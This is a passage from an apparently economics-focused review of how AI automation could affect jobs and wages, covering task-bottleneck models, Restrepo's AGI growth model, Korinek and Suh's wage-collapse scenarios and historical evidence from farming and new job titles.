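The order of the steps also affects whether a firm uses AI. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI and two that do not, so half the job is exposed whatever the order. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI. If the suitable steps are adjacent, the firm gives both to AI and total time falls from 28 units to about 24.

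To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined the exposure ratings from Eloundou's team with Anthropic's data on which tasks people use Claude for. O\*NET does not list tasks in order, so they asked a language model to order them. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, whose steps practitioners had written down in order. In both data sets, the steps that AI carries out cluster more than they would by chance, although the average run is short, at 1.45 tasks in O\*NET. In the O\*NET data, AI is also about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it does the one next to it, after adjusting for the type of occupation or work.

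The evidence on whole workflows is weaker. Processes with scattered exposure used AI less than equally exposed ones with clustered exposure, but only in the data where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps. When a language model supplied the order, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Demirer and colleagues describe all these results as associations, not as effects of AI.

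### Who can do the remaining tasks

In the three-task example, the translator's pay would typically rise with her output, assuming few other people can do what she does. Autor and Thompson's *Expertise*, which compares accounting and inventory clerks, examines how many people can do the tasks that remain.

In this model, each task requires a certain level of expertise. A worker can do any task up to her level and none above it, and she must be able to do every task in her job that machines haven't taken over. Automating an occupation's hardest tasks therefore opens it to more people, while automating its easy tasks doesn't, which explains why the two kinds of clerk fared so differently.

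If almost anyone could do the translator's client work, her pay could fall even though her output had nearly doubled. The focus effect is the same size no matter how many people can do the work, so a forecast needs both models.

Autor and Thompson assume that demand for each occupation's output has an elasticity above 1, but they accept another possible explanation for the shrinking number of accounting clerks, which is that software made the clerks more productive and firms had no more bookkeeping for them to do. The bundles of tasks that make up occupations also changed considerably over the period they studied. Autor found that 64.5 per cent of the tasks that occupations lost between 1977 and 2018 were routine, while 75.6 per cent of those they gained were abstract, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*.

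The model also assumes that some work always remains for people. Every occupation in it contains generic tasks that need no training, such as greeting customers or boxing light items, and machines never take these over. As automation advances, one occupation after another loses all its expert tasks, and anyone can then do the remaining work. Employment in such an occupation rises at first and later slowly declines. The assumption was reasonable for 1980 to 2018, when machines were bad at handling objects, but broad automation includes the generic tasks too.

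### When machines reach the last task

The O-ring argument implies that a worker is protected only while some task resists automation. In the three-task example, the translator's contribution is the difference between output with her on the client work, 3*q*², and output without her, *q*³. She adds 2 units at a machine quality of 1, 4 at a quality of 2, about 3 at 2.5, and nothing at 3. Her contribution is greatest when the machines are two-thirds as good as they need to be to replace her, so rising pay is weak evidence that a job is safe. Gans argues, more cautiously, that the effect on wages becomes less predictable once full automation is credible, because the worker may be contributing more just as the firm gains an alternative to her.

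Firms also have the strongest reason to automate the last task. In a newsletter article, Imas imagines a firm spending $10 million to automate one task. The firm saves only some of a worker's time if 19 other tasks still need a person, but it saves her whole wage if that task is the only one left. A reader commenting on the article infers that firms will hardly invest until others have automated the rest of the job, and will then replace the worker more or less overnight.

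The article uses the argument to warn about jobs with few tasks. It predicts that long-haul truck drivers will be at more risk than management consultants, despite consultants' higher exposure scores, because long-haul drivers do little besides drive. The argument works for long-haul drivers, but the article applies it to a broader category of about 3 million drivers, some of whom do more than drive.

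Multiplying task qualities also works against people once machines are more reliable than they are. Suppose machines do nine of a process's ten tasks at a quality of 0.99. If a person does the tenth at 0.95, the product keeps 87 per cent of its value, and if a machine does it at 0.99, the product keeps 90 per cent. If the other nine tasks were done at a quality of only 0.8, the person's mistakes would destroy about a seventh as much value. The loss from using a less reliable person for one task therefore grows as the machines doing the others improve. Kremer reached a related result about workers, that when production runs in stages, the most reliable people should do the last ones, where a mistake wastes the most earlier work. By this reasoning, a human checker at the end of a chain makes sense only while she catches more errors than a machine would.

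Earlier technologies tended to automate only part of a job. Accounting software could not talk to clients, so accountants kept that task for decades. When models improve at drafting, revising and conversation all at once, less time passes between automating a job's first task and its last. If machines eventually do every task well, people will keep the last one only if buyers prefer a person or the law requires one.

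### Measuring the bottlenecks

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasters should study "the structure of bottlenecks" instead of average exposure. In their model, a bottleneck is a task that limits the value of the whole job. Checking the liability clause in a translated contract could be a bottleneck even if it takes only ten minutes of a two-day job. Existing indices do not measure bottlenecks in this sense. *Who Counts as Exposed?* instructs a language model to rate each task by its bottleneck, but defines the bottleneck as the subtasks that take up most of the worker's time, so checking the liability clause would hardly count.

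A forecast for even one occupation would require knowing how well people and machines do each task, how quality changes with time, which tasks ruin the others when done badly, and how much more customers would buy at a lower price. Hampole and colleagues infer exposure from the wording of résumés, Demirer and colleagues partly rely on a language model's guess at the order of work, and Autor and Thompson infer expertise from vocabulary. None of them observed how workers divided their time before and after adoption or how well they did the remaining tasks. Gans lists both among the data researchers should collect.

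Firms may also change which tasks make up a job while researchers are measuring it. In an example from Gans, a hospital where AI begins to read images could combine a radiologist's consultations with oversight of the AI in one role, or split them between a clinician and a specialist. His *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* suggests that jobs tend to split when the machine has standardised interfaces, and can widen when running it requires the worker's knowledge of the context. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that bundles of tasks hold together better when nobody can tell in advance which ones a customer will need. Both are reasonable guides to where the focus effect might last, but neither includes a numerical estimate.

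The closest available estimate comes from Hampole and colleagues, who find that AI exposure accounts for about 14 per cent of the variation in how occupations' shares of employment grew over the period they studied. That estimate includes the growth of the firms that adopted AI, and it describes past data. Nobody has yet published a bottleneck-based forecast for named occupations and then checked it, the way Coelli and Borland checked Frey and Osborne's scores.

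The same arithmetic can be applied more crudely to benchmarks. The best models matched an expert on about 74 per cent of single tasks in GDPval but only 16 per cent of whole projects in the Remote Labor Index. If a project required success on six independent tasks, a 74 per cent success rate on each would give 16 per cent for the whole. The match is partly luck, since the two tests use different tasks and models, and failures within a project are unlikely to be independent. But on the same assumption, single-task success would have had to rise only from about 54 to 74 per cent to raise project success from 2.5 to 16 per cent, as happened in nine months. A further rise to 90 per cent on single tasks would raise project success to 53 per cent. Steady progress on single tasks can therefore have little effect on whole jobs for years and then change them quickly.

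## Models of an economy in which machines can do every task

In the O-ring models, a person keeps her job as long as machines do at least one of its tasks badly. Once machines do every task better, a firm may still hire her if she costs less than they do. Economists have built models of whole economies to work out when that would happen and how much she would earn. The answers depend mostly on compute (the computing capacity that AI systems run on) and on what else its owners could do with it.

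### Comparative advantage

Suppose that in an hour a unit of compute can produce either 100 units of research or 10 of care, while a person can produce either 1 unit of research or 5 of care. Compute is better at both, but using it to produce a unit of care means forgoing 10 units of research, compared with only a fifth of a unit for the person. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in care.

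If people want 5 units of care, compute needs half an hour to provide them and can produce only 50 units of research in the other half. If the person provides the care, compute can produce the full 100, so leaving her idle would lose 50 units of research. Leaving her idle would still lose some output however good the machines get, although the loss may become very small.

This settles who should do the care, but does little to determine the pay. The person saves half a unit of compute, so nobody would pay her more than half a unit costs. Her wage is at most $10 an hour if a unit rents for $20 an hour, and at most $1 if it rents for $2, although her skills and comparative advantage are the same. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them, or pay above any given level. People still keep horses for entertainment, but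 far fewer horses than before the car. A comment on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that about a fifth of people in Africa are undernourished today, although they too have a comparative advantage in something.

A worker isn't necessarily poorer on a wage of $1 than on a wage of $10. If compute rents for $20 and she earns $10, a unit of care costs $2 and she can buy 5 units. If compute rents for $2 and she earns $1, care costs 20 cents and she can still buy 5 units. Her pay rises and falls with the price of anything that compute produces, but it can fall far behind the price of land, and perhaps of food and electricity. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how scarce those things will become.

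### Restrepo's model

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, extends this reasoning to a whole economy. For each kind of work, *α* is the compute needed to replace an hour of a person's labour. In the example, *α* is 0.5 for care and 0.01 for research. Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, so *α* eventually settles at a finite value for every kind of work, and that total compute grows without limit.

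He separates *bottleneck* work from *supplementary* work. If the amount of bottleneck work stays fixed, either the economy cannot keep growing or the price of that work rises without limit. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, logistics and defence. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, and its price stays bounded. An earlier draft, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), calls it "accessory" work.

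Comparative advantage does not guarantee that people will keep some bottleneck work to themselves for good. Suppose 100 people provide all the care, 500 units an hour, while compute does only research. As compute grows, research grows but care does not. If care is a bottleneck, its price rises until a unit is worth more than the 10 units of research that compute would give up to provide it. The owners of compute can then earn more by moving some of it into care. People may go on providing care, but no longer all of it. The textbook case in which two trading countries each specialise doesn't apply because compute is like a country that keeps growing, and a large enough country makes both goods and sets their relative price.

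From then on, an hour of the person's care is worth exactly half a unit of compute. If all work is bottleneck work and everyone has the same skill, total output is

output = *A* × (*Q* + 0.5 × *H*)

where *Q* is the amount of compute, *H* is the number of people and *A* is the output of one unit of compute. In the full model, each skill has its own number in place of 0.5, based on whichever of a person's possible tasks would take the most compute to copy. Before AGI, extra compute may be of little use without more people. Afterwards the two simply add up, so output can grow as fast as compute does, even if the population never grows.

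In the formula, the work of 100 people is worth 50 units of compute. Workers receive half of all income when the economy has 50 units of compute, 5 per cent when it has 950, and 1 per cent when it has 4,950, but their wage is the same in all three cases. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all human brains together would account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

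The cost of compute also caps pay in supplementary work, because anyone who earned more than it would cost to replace them would be replaced. People keep this work because so many of them are available to do it that its price is too low to justify using compute. The work can therefore last, but its wages cannot keep rising forever.

Restrepo also shows that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to and earn their old wages. If they were earning less outside the zone, moving them would raise the economy's output, which can't happen if markets already use everyone efficiently. The guarantee covers workers as a group, so people whose skills are cheap to copy can still earn less than before. Restrepo acknowledges that it also fails if the zone needs land or energy that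 AI companies are bidding for. He expects AI to expand the supply of both and argues that wages and land rents together would still rise, but that is little help to workers who own no land.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16 per cent of real wage growth in the United States between 1954 and 2019. In their model, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker, and fall if automation pushes the share below it. They estimate that all 12 industrialised countries they studied are still above that point. Their data come from decades of partial automation, so the estimates can't show where the labour share would stop falling under AGI.

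### What the model leaves to people

Restrepo's examples of supplementary work are arts and crafts, literature, hospitality, design, customer support, judicial work and academic economics. The earlier draft adds religious and civic organisations, nature preservation and fine dining. He suggests that the economy may be able to grow without a large part of the work people now do, and that machines may never take over that work. The Fortune article *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presented this possibility as a forecast.

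Restrepo's list is only illustrative. People keep an occupation only if demand for it doesn't grow without limit and copying it takes more compute than the job is worth. Restrepo doesn't estimate whether any occupation meets either condition. Customer support is on his list but is among the occupations most exposed to current AI. Literary translation may well be supplementary, but a machine needs very little compute to produce the 2,500 words a translator writes in a day, so the limit on her pay would be low. She would earn more by using whichever of her other skills takes the most compute to copy.

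The model also assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing human touch. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked that touch. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers machines that can replace people without being perfect substitutes for them. One example is output = (√*K* + √*L*)², where *K* is machines and *L* is people. With one person and one machine, the wage is 2 and the labour share is 50 per cent. With 100 machines the wage is 11 and the share 9 per cent, and with 10,000 machines they are 101 and 1 per cent. Machines can produce everything without people in this example, but wages rise without limit because people still contribute something slightly different. Some buyers may prefer a person, for instance. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* also concludes that the labour share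 will probably fall towards zero, but does not predict whether wages will rise or fall.

### Scarce compute, land and energy

The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. In his example, a certain amount of compute can do either $1,000 of medical work or $2,000 of electrical engineering in an hour, while a human doctor can do $200 of medical work. The compute therefore goes to engineering, and the human doctor sees the patient. He writes that if AI raised income per head to $10 million, rich people would happily pay $2,000 for an appointment. But they would pay a human doctor that much only if an AI appointment cost about as much, so his case depends on compute staying expensive.

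Readers objected that compute will become extremely cheap. Smith replied that richer societies demand more of everything that AI makes, so the value of compute in its best use rises without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute instead settles at the constant *A*, and wages stop growing. The value does rise without limit when he lets AI do scientific research as well, because technology then improves as compute grows, and each unit of compute and each hour of work produces more. If compute grew by 20 per cent a year and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate (his parameter *β* equal to 2), output would grow by 30 per cent a year and wages by 10 per cent. Workers' share of income would still shrink towards zero.

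Smith's argument requires a constraint that limits AI but not people. Compute meets this condition because human brains don't run on chips, but energy doesn't because people need it too. Horses lost their jobs even though they kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, because they competed with cars for city land and human attention. Similarly, Smith writes, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people could not afford fuel or food.

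Suppose that, in the example, chips became so cheap that the rent on compute paid for little except land and energy. The person's wage, which equals the rent on half a unit of compute, would then cover little more than the land and energy that half a unit uses. She could live on her wage only if the half unit that replaces her needed at least as much land and energy as she does.

Smith expects chips to remain expensive. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, as evidence that energy is not the main limit on compute. He also expects governments to step in before people starve, and now presents his argument as a case for some limits on data centres. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) adds that money saved on automated goods can be spent competing for things in fixed supply, and that each household's outcome depends on how much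 of the fixed asset it owns.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that full automation may push wages below subsistence, but they expect most people to be much better off through other income, such as investment returns. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this view. They do not forecast paid work. If they are right, some people might still work for very little pay while living on other income.

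### When wages collapse

Susskind includes comparative advantage among his three limits to automation. He has also modelled an economy in which machines confine workers to a shrinking set of tasks until wages reach zero. More optimistic models assume that the economy keeps creating enough new tasks for people.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to full automation. They order tasks by complexity, interpreted as the compute a machine would need, and let machines take on steadily more complex ones. In their model, machines and people are equally productive at every task machines can do. Tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

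Labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the amount of capital and *L* the amount of labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, that happens at 91 per cent. Beyond this point, so few tasks need people that some workers have to do tasks that a machine could do equally well, and the wage equals what a unit of capital earns. The table applies the paper's formulas with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, one of the values used in the paper, and sets the wage in an economy without automation to 1.

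| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with ten times as much capital as labour | Wage with unlimited capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 11 |
| 90% | 1.2 | 100 |
| 99% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Automation raises wages at first because machines do some tasks in abundance and people can concentrate on the others. Later, if capital doesn't keep up with automation, too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks and wages fall. With unlimited capital, wages rise until the last task is automated and then collapse.

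Smith's description of an abrupt wage collapse at the end holds in this model only if there is plenty of capital. In Korinek and Suh's main AGI simulation, where machines can do every task after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. If full automation takes only five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages fall and then start to recover in about the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

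With the values used in these simulations, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds, and stays there while output grows by 18 per cent a year.

Restrepo's guarantee on total wages is compatible with this result. In the table, the wage is the same with no automation and with full automation, so workers are no worse off than they would be without any machines. Restrepo likewise compares AGI with an economy that has no compute. But in Korinek and Suh's simulations machines already do 61 per cent of tasks at the start, and much of today's pay depends on such machines. People in a zone without AI would still need tractors and factories, and would have to pay the going price for them. A guarantee of pre-machine wages would therefore not prevent pay from falling below today's level.

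Resources in fixed supply make the outlook for wages worse. Korinek and Suh add a resource such as minerals that receives a tenth of income, and assume that machines take over tasks at a slow, steady pace and never reach the last one. Wages in that scenario would rise forever without the resource, but with it they peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after about 25. Innovation by AI, however, can raise wages as well as returns to capital. If workers differ in how easy they are to automate, a shrinking group of "superstars" earns more and more while most people's labour loses much of its value.

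### Weak links

The table's last column shows why some economists expect AI to transform the economy slowly. When tasks are complements, unlimited output from half of them only quadruples total output, and the people who do the remaining tasks become very valuable. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) call these remaining tasks "weak links", and their model applies O-ring reasoning to the whole economy.

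Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of capital at tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The main benefit of automation is therefore that it moves tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as fast.

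In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when the last weak links disappear. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, writes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and those of AI companies to this assumption about weak links.

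These simulations model growth rather than wages, but their logic implies that people who do the remaining tasks would stay scarce and well paid for decades. How long depends on the speed of automation, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks had been automated in each year, an approach they call "heroic". The slow scenario also assumes that a technology that can learn almost any task will spread through the economy much as tractors and spreadsheets did. Weak links delay a collapse in wages, but one could still happen later.

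### Physical work

Physical tasks are the most obvious candidates for weak links. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, require far more computation from machines than logic or arithmetic. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, cites estimates of 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second for a language model's reasoning and 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for a robot's manipulation or navigation. If essential physical work is impossible to automate and always accounts for a fixed share of the economy's spending, workers keep that share of income however much compute there is.

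Restrepo does not assume that every task costs the same to automate, although Bara claims to relax such an assumption. Bara gets a different result by making some physical tasks infinitely costly to automate, or by limiting total compute. An infinite cost means that machines can't do the task, which rules out AGI as Restrepo defines it. In Bara's numerical example the cost is very large but finite, and the labour share falls to about half after 11.5 years, when machines can do all cognitive work. It reaches zero by year 100, because machines can do the physical work too after about 92 years. The example has only half a million workers. With a thousand times as many, and compute still growing at 22 per cent a year, automating the physical work would take about 35 years longer.

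Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32 per cent higher by 2030 and employment moves out of cognitive occupations. Cognitive wages are 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other occupations grow faster than they otherwise would. A shift like this could matter a great deal to people choosing a career now.

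Construction workers on data-centre projects earn about $81,800 a year, 32 per cent more than on other projects, according to figures from the hiring platform Skillit reported by Lichtenberg. In Restrepo's model, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a premium like this during the transition, then lose it suddenly when machines can do the last of those tasks. If scarce compute is what limits automation, machines take over tasks gradually, and workers have more time to move to other work. The data-centre premium may simply reflect a building boom, so it is weak evidence that AI is making physical labour scarce.

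### The quantities that matter

The most important number in Restrepo's model is the compute needed to replace an hour of a person's work, and no published estimate gives it for individual occupations. His estimates of brain capacity are a rough substitute. He puts the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second, which would have to double between 16 and 23 times to match the brains of 8 billion people. But replicating a person's work may take far less computation than their brain performs. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time workers. With efficient open models, the number of agents could be in the billions. These figures don't measure how much of a person's job an agent can do.

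Epoch AI also finds that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. If compute became 13 times better at both research and care, the carer in the example would save less than 0.04 units of compute, and at a rent of $20 an hour her wage could be at most 77 cents an hour. But research and care would also be 13 times cheaper, so she could buy as much of them as before. If compute improved only at care, her wage would buy about 4 units of research instead of 50. What her wage can buy therefore depends on how fast machines improve at her work compared with everything else, and general benchmarks don't measure that.

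Today's rent on compute is easy to observe, but it may be a poor guide to the rent under AGI. Korinek and Suh think that compute could earn very high returns for a while, perhaps a long while, and then only as much as other capital. According to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, even a fixed stock of compute earns rent only while people want more computation than it can deliver. It is also unclear how much of the future rent would pay for chips and how much for land and energy, which determines whether Smith's argument or the comparison with horses applies.

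Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which supports treating tasks as complements. That estimate comes from a period when machines could do only some tasks, and Korinek and Suh's threshold for the collapse of wages doesn't depend on it. Their results depend much more on how many very hard tasks exist and how quickly machines become able to do them. Wages can rise forever if enough hard tasks always remain and nothing else is in fixed supply, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything. Nobody has measured how many very hard tasks there are.

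On *Justified Posteriors*, a podcast on the Empiricrafting Substack, one host gave a 70 per cent chance that real wages will be higher a century after AGI than they are today, and raised it to 71 per cent after discussing Restrepo's paper. The other host wouldn't give a number, because he thought the answer depended on how the transition went.

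## The historical argument that workers move to new work

Economists who expect people to keep finding work often rely on history more than on models. Earlier machines also replaced workers, yet far more people have jobs now than before those machines arrived. The argument has five premises:

1. Machines took over work that people had been paid to do.
2. The products of that work became cheaper, and real incomes rose.
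3. People spent much of the gain on things that machines did badly.
4. New occupations appeared to supply those things.
5. Displaced workers, or their children, moved into the growing occupations, and employment recovered.

The conclusion is that the same will happen after AI.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2015 essay *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses* notes that real wages and the number of jobs have grown fairly steadily in industrialised countries since the middle of the nineteenth century. Many economists dismiss the fear of lasting job losses as the "lump of labour fallacy", the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work. The amount of work can grow without limit, but that guarantees jobs only if people, rather than machines, do the additional work.

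### Farm work

Farming is the standard example. Agriculture employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900, 21.5 per cent in 1930, 16 per cent in 1945, 4 per cent in 1970 and 1.9 per cent in 2000 (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005, *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy*). Farms now provide about 2.5 million jobs, still under 2 per cent of the total (Arkansas Farm Bureau, *More Than Food*), and they produce far more food than in 1900 on about the same amount of land.

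A small example shows how this can happen without lasting unemployment. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who all earn the same. 40 grow food and 60 do everything else. Free machines then let each farmer grow twice as much, and the price of food halves. People eat a quarter more, and 25 farmers can now grow all of it. Spending on food falls from 40 per cent of all income to 25 per cent, and the money saved is exactly enough to employ the other 15 farmers in making something else.

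Better jobs elsewhere also drew people off the land. Farming's share of the workforce nearly halved between 1900 and 1930, though farms in 1930 still had 18.7 million horses and mules and fewer than a million tractors. Workers can move to new work only if employers are hiring. In the 1930s there were few jobs off the farm, although farm incomes were low even by the standards of the Depression.

The speed of the change also affected how many farmers had to switch jobs. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, so an occupation can shrink that fast without anybody changing jobs. Farming's share of the workforce fell by about 2 per cent a year from 1900 to 1930, which retirement and children choosing other work could largely have covered. From 1945 to 1970 it fell by more than 5 per cent a year, so many farmers must have left in mid-career. Other households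 kept farming but also earned money elsewhere. By 1970 more than half of farm households had income from work off the farm, and by 2002, 93 per cent did.

Some of the work also moved along the supply chain. Farming, food manufacturing, wholesaling and retailing together employ more than 24 million Americans, about ten for every job on a farm. Tractors couldn't process or sell crops, so cheaper crops created work for people who did. A general technology might automate processing and selling as well as farming.

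### Job titles added since 1940

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured how much new work appeared using the US Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles. People describe their jobs to the census in their own words, and coders look up each description in the index. When coders keep meeting a job that fits no title, managers decide whether to add one. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions of the index and discarded mere rewordings to identify each decade's new titles, which include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counsellor in 1970, fingernail technician in 2000 and sommelier in 2010.

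Autor and colleagues estimate that roughly 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production work. But the Bureau does not count how many people hold each title, so the estimate assumes that if 40 per cent of an occupation's titles are new, 40 per cent of its workers hold them. They checked this assumption against the 1940 census, which recorded people's own descriptions of their jobs. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have a larger share of workers in those titles, but less than proportionally, so 60 per cent may be too high.

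A new job title often describes a speciality within an existing occupation. If occupational coders added "video game translator", everyone with that title would count as doing new work, though a translator from 1940 would recognise most of the job.

New work keeps appearing, but how quickly it follows a new technology is also uncertain, because estimates of how much work is new conflict. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, report that job titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8 per cent of work in 1990, and titles added in the 1990s for 11.4 per cent of work in 2000. They also cite earlier estimates by the economist Jeffrey Lin, in which the share falls from 8.2 per cent in 1990 to 4.4 per cent in 2000.

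Autor and colleagues also asked which inventions bring new work. They compared the text of patents with each occupation's job titles, which describe what it produces, and with its list of tasks. They counted patents that resemble the job titles as augmenting the occupation and patents that resemble the tasks as automating it. For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails augments the work of nail technicians, while a 1976 patent for a mail-processing machine automates the work of mail handlers.

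Occupations with more augmenting patents gained more new job titles and more jobs, while automating patents brought no new titles and reduced employment. Autor and colleagues found the same pattern when they used only the variation in patents that stemmed from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which makes it more likely that the inventions caused the changes. Automation's harmful effect on demand for labour appears to have grown since 1980, while augmentation's beneficial effect has not. The team warns, however, that its measures are too rough to settle this.

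The fourth premise therefore does not follow from the first. New occupations came from other inventions and from growing demand, which happened to come at the same time as automation. In the same data, competition from Chinese imports slowed the appearance of new job titles, and changes in the population's age that raised demand for an occupation sped it up.

### Where the extra income went

In the example of 100 workers, people spend the money they save on food elsewhere. Economists have two explanations for why so much of it went to services. The first is a price effect. Productivity grew faster on farms and in factories than in schools and restaurants, so services became relatively expensive, and people did not cut back on them enough to keep their share of spending from rising. The second is an income effect, which economists describe by saying that services such as health, schooling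 and restaurants have a high income elasticity. A family whose income doubles does not eat twice as much, but it may well spend three times as much on these services.

In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects* (2020), Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimated income and price effects using data from 39 countries since the Second World War, along with household surveys from the United States and India. They found that demand rises most with income for services and least for farm products. In their model, income effects account for over 73 per cent of the shift in employment between sectors within countries. An earlier study by Timo Boppart found that the two effects contributed about equally. Comin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to his model, which ties income effects to price effects. In their own data, income effects do not seem to fade as countries get richer.

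Price effects arise because machines improve some sectors faster than others, so they would weaken if broad automation improved every sector. Income effects only require people to get richer.

Comin and colleagues estimated how demand moves between sectors, but the service sector employed so many people partly because machines were bad at its work. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, counts a streaming subscription, which is also a service, among the purchases that involve almost no human labour. He is still optimistic, partly because workers receive 67 per cent of value added in the industries that use the most software and only 55 per cent in those that use the least. That may be only because industries with many office workers buy more software. Testing whether software raised the workers' share would require following the same industries as they adopted it.

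### What machines left for people

For *Technology and Labor Markets*, Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues (2025) had a language model with web search describe the tasks of each American occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, then measured how closely those tasks resembled the patents of the time. The model's descriptions of early jobs, such as a clerk's in 1870, may be unreliable. The results for 1880 to 1920 also differ from the rest, probably because the census changed its definitions of occupations.

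Employment grew less in occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to new inventions. This shortfall in growth was smaller where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, as Hampole and colleagues also found for recent AI.

The kind of task also mattered. Inventions aimed at manual tasks were associated with falling employment throughout. Those aimed at cognitive tasks were associated with rising employment until about the 1960s and falling employment afterwards. Inventions aimed at interpersonal tasks had no systematic link with employment, but there were few of them in any period.

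For most of the twentieth century, machines reduced the demand for manual labour, and people could respond by staying longer at school. Demand moved towards occupations with better-educated workers, higher pay and more women. After 1980, these moves became less favourable for some workers. Autor and colleagues found that new work for people without a college education had been largely in middle-paid production and clerical jobs, but then shifted towards low-paid personal and health services.

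Schmidt and colleagues expect AI to partly reverse the long trend in the medium run, raising relative demand for lower-paid occupations with less educated workers and more men. They assume that AI automates cognitive tasks that don't need much experience. If they are right, the advice to get more education and leave manual work, which served people well for a century, could be wrong now, at least until robots improve. Interpersonal work has the best historical record, but no machine could hold a conversation during that period, and call centres are already losing staff.

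### What moving cost

The people who took the new jobs were often not the ones who lost the old ones. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2019) used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' career guide to identify occupations in which American employment had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s. They then tracked what happened to Swedes who worked in those occupations in 1985.

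Between 1986 and 2013, these workers earned about 5 per cent less in total than others of similar age, education and pay, a loss of roughly 17 months' average pay. Compared with people in similar occupations and industries, they earned about 2 per cent less, or roughly 7 months' average pay. Workers in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent, or two to three years' pay. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time lost and retraining for just under a tenth.

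The lowest-paid workers lost the most, which is surprising. Edin and colleagues explain why this is surprising using the example of typists who might become cashiers. If changing jobs cost nothing, the best typists should lose the most, because they are unlikely to be equally outstanding cashiers, while the worst typists have little to lose. The opposite result suggests that switching is expensive, especially for people who would not be particularly good at the new job either. Schmidt and colleagues also found that exposure to new technology reduced employment more among older workers than younger ones.

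The average loss of 2 to 5 per cent in Sweden is modest compared with the 7 to 14 per cent found in studies of mass layoffs in the United States. Employers can often shrink an occupation through retirement and reduced hiring, and the Swedish government spent heavily on helping people into other work. Losses were higher in the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008, when fewer employers were hiring. The Swedish figures are good evidence of what workers lose by leaving a shrinking occupation when most others are not shrinking, but they don't show what workers would lose if many occupations shrank at once.

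New work may also take years to show up. Esposito and Zhang followed American firms from 1978 to 1998 as computers spread. Firms that already existed in 1978 lost 5.7 million jobs, while newer firms grew to employ 45.7 million people, about 42 per cent of the total. Early figures could therefore overstate AI's lasting damage to employment, because existing firms' job cuts appear in the data before new firms have grown. But new firms replace old ones in any period, and many of them employ people in familiar occupations. In the industries most exposed to automation, existing firms had clearly lost ground by 1982, but the estimate of newer firms' gains by 1998 is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

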